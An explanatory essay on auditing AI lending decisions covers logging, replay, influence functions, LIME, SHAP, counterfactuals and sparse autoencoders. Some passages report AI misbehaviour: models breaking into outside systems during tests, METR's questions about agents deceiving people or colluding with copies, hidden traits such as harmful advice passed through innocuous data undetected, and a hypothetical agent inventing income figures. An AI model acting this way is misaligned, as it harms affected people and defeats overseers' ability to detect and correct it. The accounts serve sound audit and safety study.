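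Some causes of an agent's behavior are events that a good log records. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that normally looks up a customer's orders but falls back on generic advice when the order system has reached its request limit. Similarly, a loan agent could draft a refusal because the credit agency's server returned nothing. An auditor who saw the empty reply in the log would have found at least part of the cause without looking inside the model.

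### Running the decision again

An auditor can replay, or rerun, a decision to check the log and test possible causes, provided the bank kept what the run depended on. For a scoring model, the weights, code, inputs and settings are enough. For a language model, the bank also needs the complete text given to the model, including standing instructions and any documents the software looked up. It also needs the settings that control random choice and a record of the software and hardware used.

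An agent is harder to replay because its surroundings change. By the time of the audit, the applicant's credit file may be different, and a live rerun might send her a second letter. The auditor therefore has to feed the agent the recorded replies from the original run. This works only until the agent makes a request it didn't make the first time, because no reply to that request was recorded.

Vendors can also make replay impossible. A bank that rents a language model over the internet has no copy of the weights and depends on the vendor to keep the old version available. Outside investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

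Even an unchanged language model is hard to replay exactly. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by calculating a probability for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how much the wording varies. Users of large models often get different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token.

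The underlying reason is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. If a computer kept only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 would round back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would again give 1,000. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and everything after that token may then differ too.

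*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes changes in the order of addition to changes in the number of requests that a server processes together. Servers group requests that arrive at about the same time, and the software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the group. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because the thousands of processors on a graphics chip finish at unpredictable times, but the paper points out that the main calculations in a language model give identical results when a chip repeats them on identical data.

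To measure the effect, they asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

He and his colleagues then rewrote the relevant calculations so that the software adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the group. All 1,000 answers came out identical. The new version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for a test batch on a smaller model. It also doesn't guarantee the same answer on a different type of chip, so the bank still has to record its hardware.

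The variation matters most to an auditor when she changes an input. If she removes the missed payment from the file and the agent drafts an approval instead of a refusal, the cause may be her edit or a busier server. To tell which with ordinary software, she would have to run both versions of the file many times and compare how often each led to a refusal. The modified software removes this variation, so any difference between two runs must come from her edit, though this doesn't show that the missed payment would matter in a slightly different file.

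A bank can avoid part of the problem by storing the output. If the log contains the letter the agent wrote, nobody has to rerun the model to find out what the applicant was told.

### Back to the training data

A bookkeeper can trace a figure back to an invoice. The equivalent for a model would be to trace an output back to the training examples that caused it. If a bank suspects that certain old loans led its small lending model to refuse an applicant, it can remove those loans, retrain the model and see whether the decision changes. Repeating this for every document used to train a large language model would take too much computation to be practical.

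Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought the technique from statistics into modern machine learning in 2017. For a training example z and a test case t, such as the refused application, the formula is

influence of z on t = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error on an example. ∇L(z) lists how much the error on z would change if each weight moved slightly. H describes how sharply the error on the whole training set curves around the final weights, and its inverse, H⁻¹, converts ∇L(z) into an estimated shift of the weights. ∇L(t)ᵀ then converts this shift into a change in the error on t. A positive result means giving z slightly more importance in training would have made the model worse on t.

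For example, suppose a bank's model has a single weight, the loss it predicts for every loan, and the bank's five old loans lost 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 thousand euros. If the error on a loan is half the squared difference between prediction and loss, training settles on the average, 2. The gradient for the bad loan is then 2 − 10 = −8 and H is 1, so increasing that loan's importance would raise the prediction at a rate of 8. Removing the bad loan, one of five, reduces its importance by a fifth, so the estimated shift is −8/5 = −1.6 and the new prediction is 0.4. Retraining on the other four loans gives 0. The estimate has the right direction but is imprecise, because removing a fifth of the data is not a small change.

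For a network with billions of weights, H has billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. Roger Grosse, Juhan Bae and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, did this for language models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They found that influence was typically spread over many training passages, so an auditor shouldn't expect to find one document behind an answer. An auditor would usually want to know what training from the beginning without a passage would produce. The estimate may not predict that, because it describes a small adjustment near the finished weights.

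The Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace in 2025. The tool takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models and, within seconds, finds the passages in it that also appear word for word in several trillion tokens of training text. This is possible because the institute publishes the training data. A reader can click on a phrase to see the web pages it occurs on. The developers warn against treating those pages as the cause of the answer. A common phrase may occur on thousands of pages, and a model may have learned a claim from text that words it differently.

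Searching the content of the training data can also miss the cause of a model's behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list in the required format and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, that copy chose the owl more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before training. The lists didn't mention owls, and a language model told to look for signs of the preference did not reliably find any.

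The transfer generally failed unless the two models started from the same or closely matched weights. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, if the models share starting weights, a small training step towards the first model's output can't push the second model away from the first one's traits, whatever the output is about. The effect of the numbers therefore depends on the weights of the particular model trained on them, and a careful reader could not decipher the numbers like a coded message.

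Models also passed on more worrying traits in the same way, including a tendency to give harmful advice. Suppose a vendor trains the bank's document-reading model on text written by an older model that undervalues applicants from one district. An auditor who searched the text for the district's name might find nothing. With a record of which model wrote the text, she would at least know where to look next. The log proposed by Ojewale and colleagues has a place to record the origin of each dataset.

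### What investigators ask for

METR gives the longest list of what an outsider would need, in a proposal for independent investigations of misbehaving AI agents published on 28 July 2026. According to The Decoder's summary, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the most serious ones. Investigators should establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether it deceived people or worked with other copies of itself. They should also check whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's planned remedy would address the cause.

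For this, investigators would need:

- to run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- complete transcripts, or the environments in which the incidents happened;
- to interview staff;
- to run classifiers, here language models with instructions on what to look for, over the training data, for example to count similar incidents during training.

METR adds that ablation tests would help. In these tests, researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower ones to establish the basic facts.

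An ordinary event log would supply the transcripts and little else on this list. The company also has to preserve models, environments and training data, which cost far more to store than a log. METR wrote the list for agents that cause serious incidents. It would be excessive for one refused loan, but reasonable for a bank that found its agent had been inventing income figures in hundreds of files.

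Anthropic engaged METR to investigate incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes an initial eight-week agreement that gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who may share confidential information.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced assessments by four outside organisations, including METR. These cover its models and safeguards in general rather than a single incident, and the terms are more restrictive for the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from one assessor, Apollo Research, on grounds such as security or intellectual property, and will choose which staff Apollo can speak to. OpenAI acknowledged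 that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones has a conflict of interest because its parent company is suing OpenAI, but these details come from the announcements.

### What organisations record now

As far as anyone has measured, practice is well behind these proposals. The most detailed study, *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025), examined how 85 machine-learning projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, used 20 software libraries for privacy, fairness, explanation and security. Of the 5,733 places in the code that called these libraries, 89.3 percent concerned privacy and only 2.1 percent fairness.

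Developers commonly log a model's accuracy, its training settings and how they prepared the data. Foalem and colleagues found that developers do not log measures of fairness or privacy, or scores for how much each input contributed to an output. An auditor may later find no record of such scores, even if the developer calculated them.

The sample probably makes the field look better than it is, because Foalem and colleagues only included projects that showed some interest in responsible AI. But public code may be a poor guide to what banks do, since they have supervisors to satisfy and keep their code private. The accompanying survey adds little evidence, since only 22 people answered, 0.8 percent of those invited.

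Reporting to existing public incident databases is voluntary, and Ezell and colleagues found that the databases usually leave out sensitive information such as an agent's written reasoning or browsing history. An entry may therefore describe the harm without enough detail to work out the cause. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and share these with investigators on request. The record should also include the system's standing instructions. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company traced this to a change in those instructions.

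A company can also keep records and fail to review some of them. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions after the Hugging Face attack and found three incidents, but according to The Straits Times it had missed a set of sessions. In August, staff found that set and, through it, a fourth incident from January. Anthropic still had the transcripts, but its first review had no complete list of what existed. An auditor should therefore start by requesting a complete list of the logs.

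Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose storing an explanation with every credit decision to fill the gap that Foalem and colleagues found. Before using a model, the lender publishes a diagram of which factors affect which others, and marks the routes by which a trait such as gender may not influence the result. Each decision then produces a signed packet with the inputs, the prediction, the contribution of each route and a hash of the diagram. A Merkle tree combines the packets' hashes in groups, then combines the groups' hashes, and so on until one hash remains. An auditor can verify one packet out of 10,000 by following a path of three levels, without recalculating the whole log.

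Because the lender commits itself in advance, it can't wait for a complaint and then choose whichever explanation method makes the model look best. But the design assumes an honest issuer, and the diagram could be wrong from the start. Kareem and Çeliktaş tested this on simulated applicants with discrimination deliberately built in, so that 45.0 percent of men and 16.3 percent of women got a loan. With a correct diagram, their measure showed that gender changed the prediction by a forbidden route for 43 percent of applicants. When they left out the direct link between gender and the decision, the figure fell to 1.2 percent. Every packet would still have been signed, sealed and verifiable, although simply comparing the two approval rates would have prompted an auditor to ask questions.

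## Explaining single decisions from outside the model

An explanation stored with a decision can be no more reliable than the method that produced it. If a bank's model is unreadable, the bank can use a post hoc method, which runs the finished model on altered copies of the applicant's file and summarises how the output changes. The best-known post hoc methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. In principle they need only the model's outputs, so they work on almost any model, including one that a vendor keeps secret.

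### LIME: a short formula fitted around one case

A model may be far too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave like a short sum near one applicant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, turned this idea into a method called LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The software takes five steps:

1. It describes the case by facts that a person can understand and that are either present or absent, such as "low income".
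2. It makes many copies of the case with some of these facts removed at random.
3. It runs the model on every copy.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a short additive formula to the outputs, so that close copies count most.

In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the copies z, where f(z) is the model's output for a copy and g(z) is the short formula's. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) falls as the copy's distance D from the original grows, and the user chooses σ to set how fast. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues used simply to limit the number of words or image patches in the explanation.

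LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one decision by a model made of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining one decision by an image network took about ten minutes.

LIME can expose faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a model that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy on unseen posts. LIME's explanation of the model's decision on one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The model had learned a quirk of the collection that wouldn't carry over to other posts.

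Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no short sum that is faithful to the model if its output changes in complicated ways even close to the case. The software can measure how badly the sum fits the copies, so an auditor who receives a LIME explanation should ask for that figure too.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Game theorists use Shapley values to divide a joint payoff among the players who contributed to it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to models under the name SHAP. The inputs are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline, such as the average score or the score of a chosen reference applicant.

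To find income's share, the software starts from the baseline and replaces the inputs one at a time with the applicant's own values. It notes how much the score changes when income's turn comes, then averages that change over every possible order. The formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of input i, M is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

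Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only additive explanation with all three of the following properties. The shares add up to the difference from the baseline. An input that is missing from the case gets no share. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's share doesn't fall.

For a model that only adds, such as the one-line loan formula, and with inputs treated as independent, each share is the weight times the distance from the average. Suppose the average applicant earns 50,000, has 0.2 missed payments and has been in the job for seven years, which gives an average score of 423. The refused applicant earns 45,000, has one missed payment and has been in the job for three years:

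- income: 2 × (45 − 50) = −10
- missed payments: −60 × (1 − 0.2) = −48
- years in the job: 5 × (3 − 7) = −20

These shares account for the difference between the average score of 423 and her score of 345. A clean record would have raised her score by 60 points, but the missed payment's share is only 48 because the average already includes some missed payments. Readers need the baseline to interpret a SHAP figure, even when the model itself is easy to read.

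The exact calculation needs a score for every set of inputs. Twenty inputs form over a million sets, so the software usually works from a sample. To save more work, it often treats the inputs as independent and fills the gaps with other applicants' values, whether or not the values fit together. It may therefore run the model on a 22-year-old with thirty years in the job. The training data contained no such person, so the model's output for that combination may be arbitrary, but it is still included in the average.

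### Two lenders with the same explanation

Suppose two lenders start every applicant at 404 points and lend at 400 or more. The lenient lender subtracts 10 points only if the applicant has both a low income and a short job history. The strict lender subtracts 10 points if either is true. An applicant with both problems scores 394 with each lender, so both refuse her.

| Version of her file | Lenient lender | Strict lender |
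|---|---|---|
| Neither fault | 404 | 404 |
| Low income only | 404 | 394 |
| Short job history only | 404 | 394 |
| Both faults | 394 | 394 |

The baseline is an applicant with neither fault, and the two faults can be added in either order. The lenient lender deducts nothing for the first fault and 10 points for the second. Each fault therefore lowers the score by 0 in one order and 10 in the other, and its share is the average, 5. The strict lender deducts 10 points for the first fault and nothing for the second, so each share is again 5.

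The two explanations are identical, even though the applicant needs to fix only one fault to get the loan from the lenient lender and both to get it from the strict one. Someone who added back 5 points for a higher income would get 399 and wrongly conclude that fixing one fault isn't enough for the lenient lender.

The software ran each model on all four versions of the file, so it had the scores that distinguish the two lenders. Averaging those scores hid the difference. An auditor who asked for the four scores instead of the two shares would see it immediately.

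The explanation also depends on the baseline, the applicant used for comparison. Suppose each lender compares the applicant with someone who also has a low income but has a long job history. The lenient lender's explanation assigns all 10 points to job history and none to income. The strict lender's explanation assigns no points to either, because that lender would have refused the comparison applicant as well. All these figures are arithmetically correct.

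LIME can tell the lenders apart, but only with suitable weights for the files. If her own file has a weight of 1, each file with one fault removed has ½, and the file with both removed has ¼, LIME's fitted formula deducts 6.7 points for each fault at the lenient lender and 3.3 at the strict one. If all four files have equal weights, it deducts 5 points for each fault at both lenders, the same as SHAP.

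### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation would show the applicant directly what she needs to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. Such an explanation states that a model returned one score because certain inputs had certain values, and would have returned another if those inputs had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change is as small as possible.

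The lenient lender would approve the applicant if she had either a higher income or a longer job history, so she has two smallest counterfactuals. The strict lender requires both changes, so there she has only one. An auditor can confirm that a proposed change works by running the model once on the changed file. Confirming that the strict lender's counterfactual is the smallest takes two more runs, one with only the income changed and one with only the job history changed.

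For larger models, a program has to search for the counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues look for the altered file x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises a score that misses the target y′, and the second penalises distance from the real file x. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. The suggested distance is the sum of the changes in all the inputs, each divided by a measure of how much that input usually varies. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs.

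They tested the method on a small network with 941 weights that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. The counterfactuals showed what would have given each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, an ordinary squared distance produced a counterfactual with a grade average of 8.4, although such averages normally stop at about 4. For the same student and network, the distance they suggested left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9.

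With the suggested distance, the counterfactuals for the two Black students in the table also changed their race to white, which is strong evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual which leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts behind the decision. A bank could truthfully tell an applicant that a higher income would have been enough for approval, even if a different ethnic origin would have been enough too. They expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better at finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

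A counterfactual can also mislead the applicant if she takes it as advice, because it keeps everything else the same. If she moves to a better-paid job, her income rises but her job history starts again, so the strict lender will still refuse her.

### When the methods disagree

People who use these tools often get conflicting explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms, and 21 had often seen such conflicts. One described two explanations of a loan denial that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against it.

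Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on eight models and four datasets. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP, and four that used gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input. For a neural network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked those facts in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German loan applications, which had 20 facts each. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs agreed on which word belonged in each of the top 11 positions less than a tenth of the time.

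The results for photographs varied more. LIME and SHAP ranked the patches of an image in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.90), but two of the gradient methods produced pixel rankings that were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

The methods can disagree and still be right, because they measure different things. At the lenient lender, for example, income's share is 5 points, but a higher income would raise the score by 10. Presenting either number as "the reason" is misleading without an explanation of what it measures.

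Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations for the defendant model to study how people choose between conflicting explanations. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP two thirds of the time when it was offered, but Gradient × Input, one of the gradient methods, only 7 percent of the time. They often based their choice on a method's theory or publication date, or on how well the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two proposed measuring faithfulness.

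An auditor who prefers explanations that match her intuition will tend to reject surprising ones, such as the weight on "Posting" that was evidence of a fault in the newsgroup model. Experience with models may not prevent this. According to Krishna and colleagues' summary of *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur and colleagues, 2020), data scientists understood explanation tools poorly and couldn't use them effectively to debug models. Auditors may do better, because their job is to question what a client gives them, or worse, because they usually know less about the methods.

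One proposed remedy is to train models so that the explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can set during training. A bank would then have fewer conflicting explanations to account for, but agreement isn't evidence of accuracy. With equal weights, LIME and SHAP both give 5 and 5 for both lenders, and the applicant still can't tell what to fix.

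*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, argues that some of the instability is unavoidable. It claims that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If income and rent rise together, one training run may produce a model that relies on income, and another may produce an equally good model that relies on rent. A faithful ranking therefore has to change from one model to the other. This matters most to an auditor who compares successive versions of a model, because explaining a single refusal only requires an explanation of the stored version that made it.

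### What attributions can fail to show

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem in the two-lender example is general. The theorem covers every method whose shares add up to the difference from the baseline and which treats each input separately when the inputs don't interact. SHAP has both properties, as does a gradient method called Integrated Gradients. The theorem requires inputs that vary continuously, as income does, so it doesn't cover the yes-or-no faults in the example. It also requires the model to come from a flexible family, such as neural networks of reasonable size.

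Under these conditions, a model can combine any share for income with any response of its score to small changes in the applicant's income. Income can therefore have a share of zero even if a small rise in income would reverse the refusal, or a large share even if small changes in income do not affect the score.

Suppose an auditor uses the shares to decide whether the score responds to income near this applicant. In the worst case,

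chance of correctly clearing a model + chance of correctly flagging one ≤ 1

She could do as well by tossing a coin, which clears half of the harmless models and flags half of the others.

Trained models might be easier to explain than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tables of data, one of them about credit approval, and three sets of images. They trained ten networks on each and used each explanation method to judge, for individual cases, whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

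The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which these methods give the right answer. But if a model is simple enough for SHAP to be reliable, people may be able to read the model directly.

People do draw the inferences that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on survival. An auditor would make the same mistake if she took a Shapley value near zero for postcode as proof that the model ignores postcode.

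Their alternative is to decide on the question first and then run the model enough times to answer it. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether changing ten features by up to 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent. With about 20,000 runs, she would never raise a false alarm and would catch over 90 percent of the sensitive models. By the same formula, five runs would be enough for a single feature. The guarantee assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change, so it doesn't cover models whose output can jump, such as decision trees. A computer can run a scoring model 20,000 times quickly, but running an agent that many times would be very expensive if it takes hundreds of steps per application.

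### Explanations from a party to the dispute

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative situations from adversarial ones and point out that the law mostly requires explanations in adversarial ones. Developers who use SHAP to debug their own model are in a cooperative situation, since they want the explanation to be right. The situation is adversarial when a bank faces a complaint, and the bank may prefer an explanation that is hard to contest. The paper's argument is based on this difference.

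The bank can mislead an applicant without lying, because it chooses the method, the baseline, the distance and, where several counterfactuals exist, which one to send. Each choice may be defensible, but the applicant can't know what the alternatives would have shown. The strict lender, for example, could pick the low-income comparison applicant and truthfully report that neither income nor job history contributed to its score. Researchers have also shown repeatedly that explanations can be made to look harmless.

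Bordt and colleagues conclude that post hoc explanations are "pointless or even harmful" in adversarial contexts. They also doubt that testing the explanations would help, because an examiner can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and would more often do better to test the decisions directly. If society isn't willing to give a bank this much discretion, the only solution they see is to forbid unreadable models for such decisions, which is close to Rudin's position.

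Their argument is strong against a list of shares, because the applicant can't test the list and, as the case of the two lenders shows, even an accurate list may not answer her question. It is weaker against a counterfactual, because an auditor with access to the model can refute a false one with a single run. A counterfactual may still be selective, but it commits the bank to a definite claim that the applicant can compare with what the bank told others.

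### The six tests

An auditor can put each method through the tests for audit evidence:

| Test | LIME | SHAP | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | As far as a short sum fits nearby | To an average over combinations, if the calculation is exact | If a second run confirms it |
| Complete enough | Not where inputs interact | Not where inputs interact | For whether this change would have been enough |
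| Reproducible | With stored random numbers and settings | With a stored baseline too | With stored search settings |
| Checkable by others | With access to the model | With access to the model and baseline data | With one run, or a few |
| Intelligible | Easy to read, easy to misread | Easy to read, easy to misread | Usually |

The remaining test, protection against later alteration, depends on how the bank seals the record and not on the method.

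*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users shouldn't overlook the uncertainty in fitting LIME's formula. Storing the random numbers lets the bank reproduce an explanation, but a different draw might have given another one. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of altered copies until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, which took 3,000 copies for LIME on their tabular data. An auditor can do the same, and if the ranking keeps changing, she shouldn't rely on it.

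### Taking the choice away from the bank

Most of these weaknesses are worse when the bank produces the explanation. An auditor who can run the stored model can choose the method and the baseline herself. To investigate a refusal, she might compare the applicant with people the bank narrowly accepted, then repeat the calculation with other baselines and report how much the shares change. If she suspects that two inputs interact, she can run the model on all four combinations, as in the table for the two lenders.

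She can also write queries that no applicant would think of. For example, she could take every refusal from last year, change only the postcode and count how many become approvals. This test answers her question about those files directly, without attribution, but it would miss discrimination through other facts that vary with ethnic origin, such as the type of job.

When the auditor can't be present as the model makes a decision, a bank can commit to an explanation method in advance. Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, recommend this for a fraud detector at a European bank that scores about 4.2 million card payments a day on 87 inputs. The software would calculate SHAP values for every payment, which takes less than 50 of the 200 milliseconds available. It would calculate counterfactuals only for blocked payments that a customer disputes or an analyst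 reviews. A customer might learn that her payment would have gone through if it had been below £120 and the shop had been in her own country.

A complete log of SHAP values would stop the bank from choosing a convenient method after a complaint. Mestre and colleagues also argue that the mathematical properties of Shapley values make such an audit trail defensible. But the explanations from the lenient and strict lenders both have those properties. The researchers also based their recommendation on scores they assigned themselves, not on tests with auditors. On their five-point compliance scale, SHAP gets 3.4, which counts as medium. Its rating rises to "high" only after they increase all compliance scores by 15 percent to account for the system's automatic blocking of payments.

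A log also doesn't prove that the explanations came from the model. Neither do the signed packets of Kareem and Çeliktaş, because a dishonest lender can sign an invented explanation. Kareem and Çeliktaş leave a way of verifying the calculation itself to future work.

In 2025, researchers proposed using cryptographic proofs to show that an explanation came from a particular model. Before using a model, a bank publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each explanation, the bank sends a proof that the agreed method produces that explanation when run on those weights. An auditor can verify the proof without seeing the model, which helps when a vendor keeps the weights secret. If the proof also covers the decision, the bank can't use one model to refuse an applicant and another to explain the refusal.

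The auditor still has to check that the bank agreed to a suitable method, with a baseline she accepts. Either of the two lenders could prove that its shares of 5 and 5 came from the committed model. To find out whether repairing one fault would be enough, she would still need the score for a file with only one fault, which the bank could prove in the same way.

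## Reading the computation inside the model

LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals depend only on a model's inputs and outputs. An auditor with the weights can also look at every number the model calculates in between, but must then work out what those numbers mean. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do this by identifying what the internal parts of a neural network compute. Most of their recent work concerns language models, such as the one a bank's loan agent uses.

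### Why single neurons are hard to read

The hidden units that Burrell inspected are also called neurons, and the number a neuron passes on during a run is its activation. Networks often pack many unrelated concepts into one neuron, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). This makes a network harder to read than if each neuron stood for one concept, so that a high activation on neuron 12 always meant a missed payment. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activations across several neurons.

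Suppose a network has only two neurons in which to record three facts about an applicant:

| Fact present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 1 | 0 |
| Low income | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Recent move | −0.5 | −0.87 |

An activation of −0.5 on neuron 1 could mean a low income or a recent move, so nobody can interpret that neuron by itself. The next layer can still separate the facts by combining both neurons. To test for low income, it multiplies neuron 1 by −0.5 and neuron 2 by 0.87, adds the results and replaces any negative total with zero. The test gives 1 for an applicant who only has a low income, and 0 for one who only has a missed payment or a recent move.

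Representing the extra concept causes what *Toy Models of Superposition* calls interference. An applicant with a missed payment and a low income produces activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and the test for low income gives 0.5 instead of 1. If all three facts are true, the patterns cancel out, and the activations are the same as for an applicant with none of them. Superposition therefore works best when few of the concepts occur at once. This suits language, because any one passage covers very few of the things people write about.

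### Sparse autoencoders

To separate concepts that share neurons, researchers train a small additional network called a sparse autoencoder. Its input is the list x of activations in one layer of the model, usually for one token. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list z, in which most numbers are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from z. Each number in z is the strength of one feature, and each feature adds a fixed pattern of activations, d, to the rebuilt list x̂:

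x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + a constant

In the standard version that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set out in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second part penalises using many features, and the researcher chooses λ, which controls the strength of the penalty.

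For the applicant with a missed payment and a low income, x is (0.5, 0.87). Let λ be 0.1. With every feature at zero, the penalty is zero but the error is 1. If the autoencoder has a feature for each fact and gives both a strength of 1, the error is zero and the penalty is 0.2, so the total falls from 1 to 0.2. But a single feature with the pattern (0.5, 0.87), meaning "missed payment and low income", would rebuild x just as well with a penalty of only 0.1. If the two facts often occur together, training may well produce the combined feature. The formula favors short descriptions of the activations, whether or not they match the concepts the network uses.

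Real autoencoders are far larger. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features, 32 times the number of activations in the layer. They set the autoencoders to use between 80 and 320 features at a time.

An autoencoder doesn't label the features it finds. To label a feature, researchers read the passages in which it is strongest and check which output words it makes more likely. Language models can draft the labels, but in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) generally found labels written by people more reliable.

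People also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. From sample passages, they took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They corrected the label by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and seeing exactly when the feature was active. A wrong label on a feature for an applicant's reliability would be harder to notice, because nobody can list every possible sentence about reliability.

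Features can also be narrower than the labels people want to give them. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Features in larger sets tended to be even more specific.

### What the features miss

Researchers often judge an autoencoder by how much of the variation in the activations it reproduces. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that this figure can be very misleading. In many models, a few huge activations create one pattern that accounts for most of the variation. If that pattern makes up 99.9 percent of the variation, an autoencoder that reproduces it perfectly but misses a third of everything else still reproduces 99.97 percent of the total. The paper's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model, reproduced 99.96 percent of all variation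 but missed 33 percent of the variation outside the dominant pattern.

Even accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known patterns. When some patterns were much more common than others, as concepts are in real text, all four designs reproduced about 71 percent of the variation. Yet three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the patterns, almost exclusively the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 percent.

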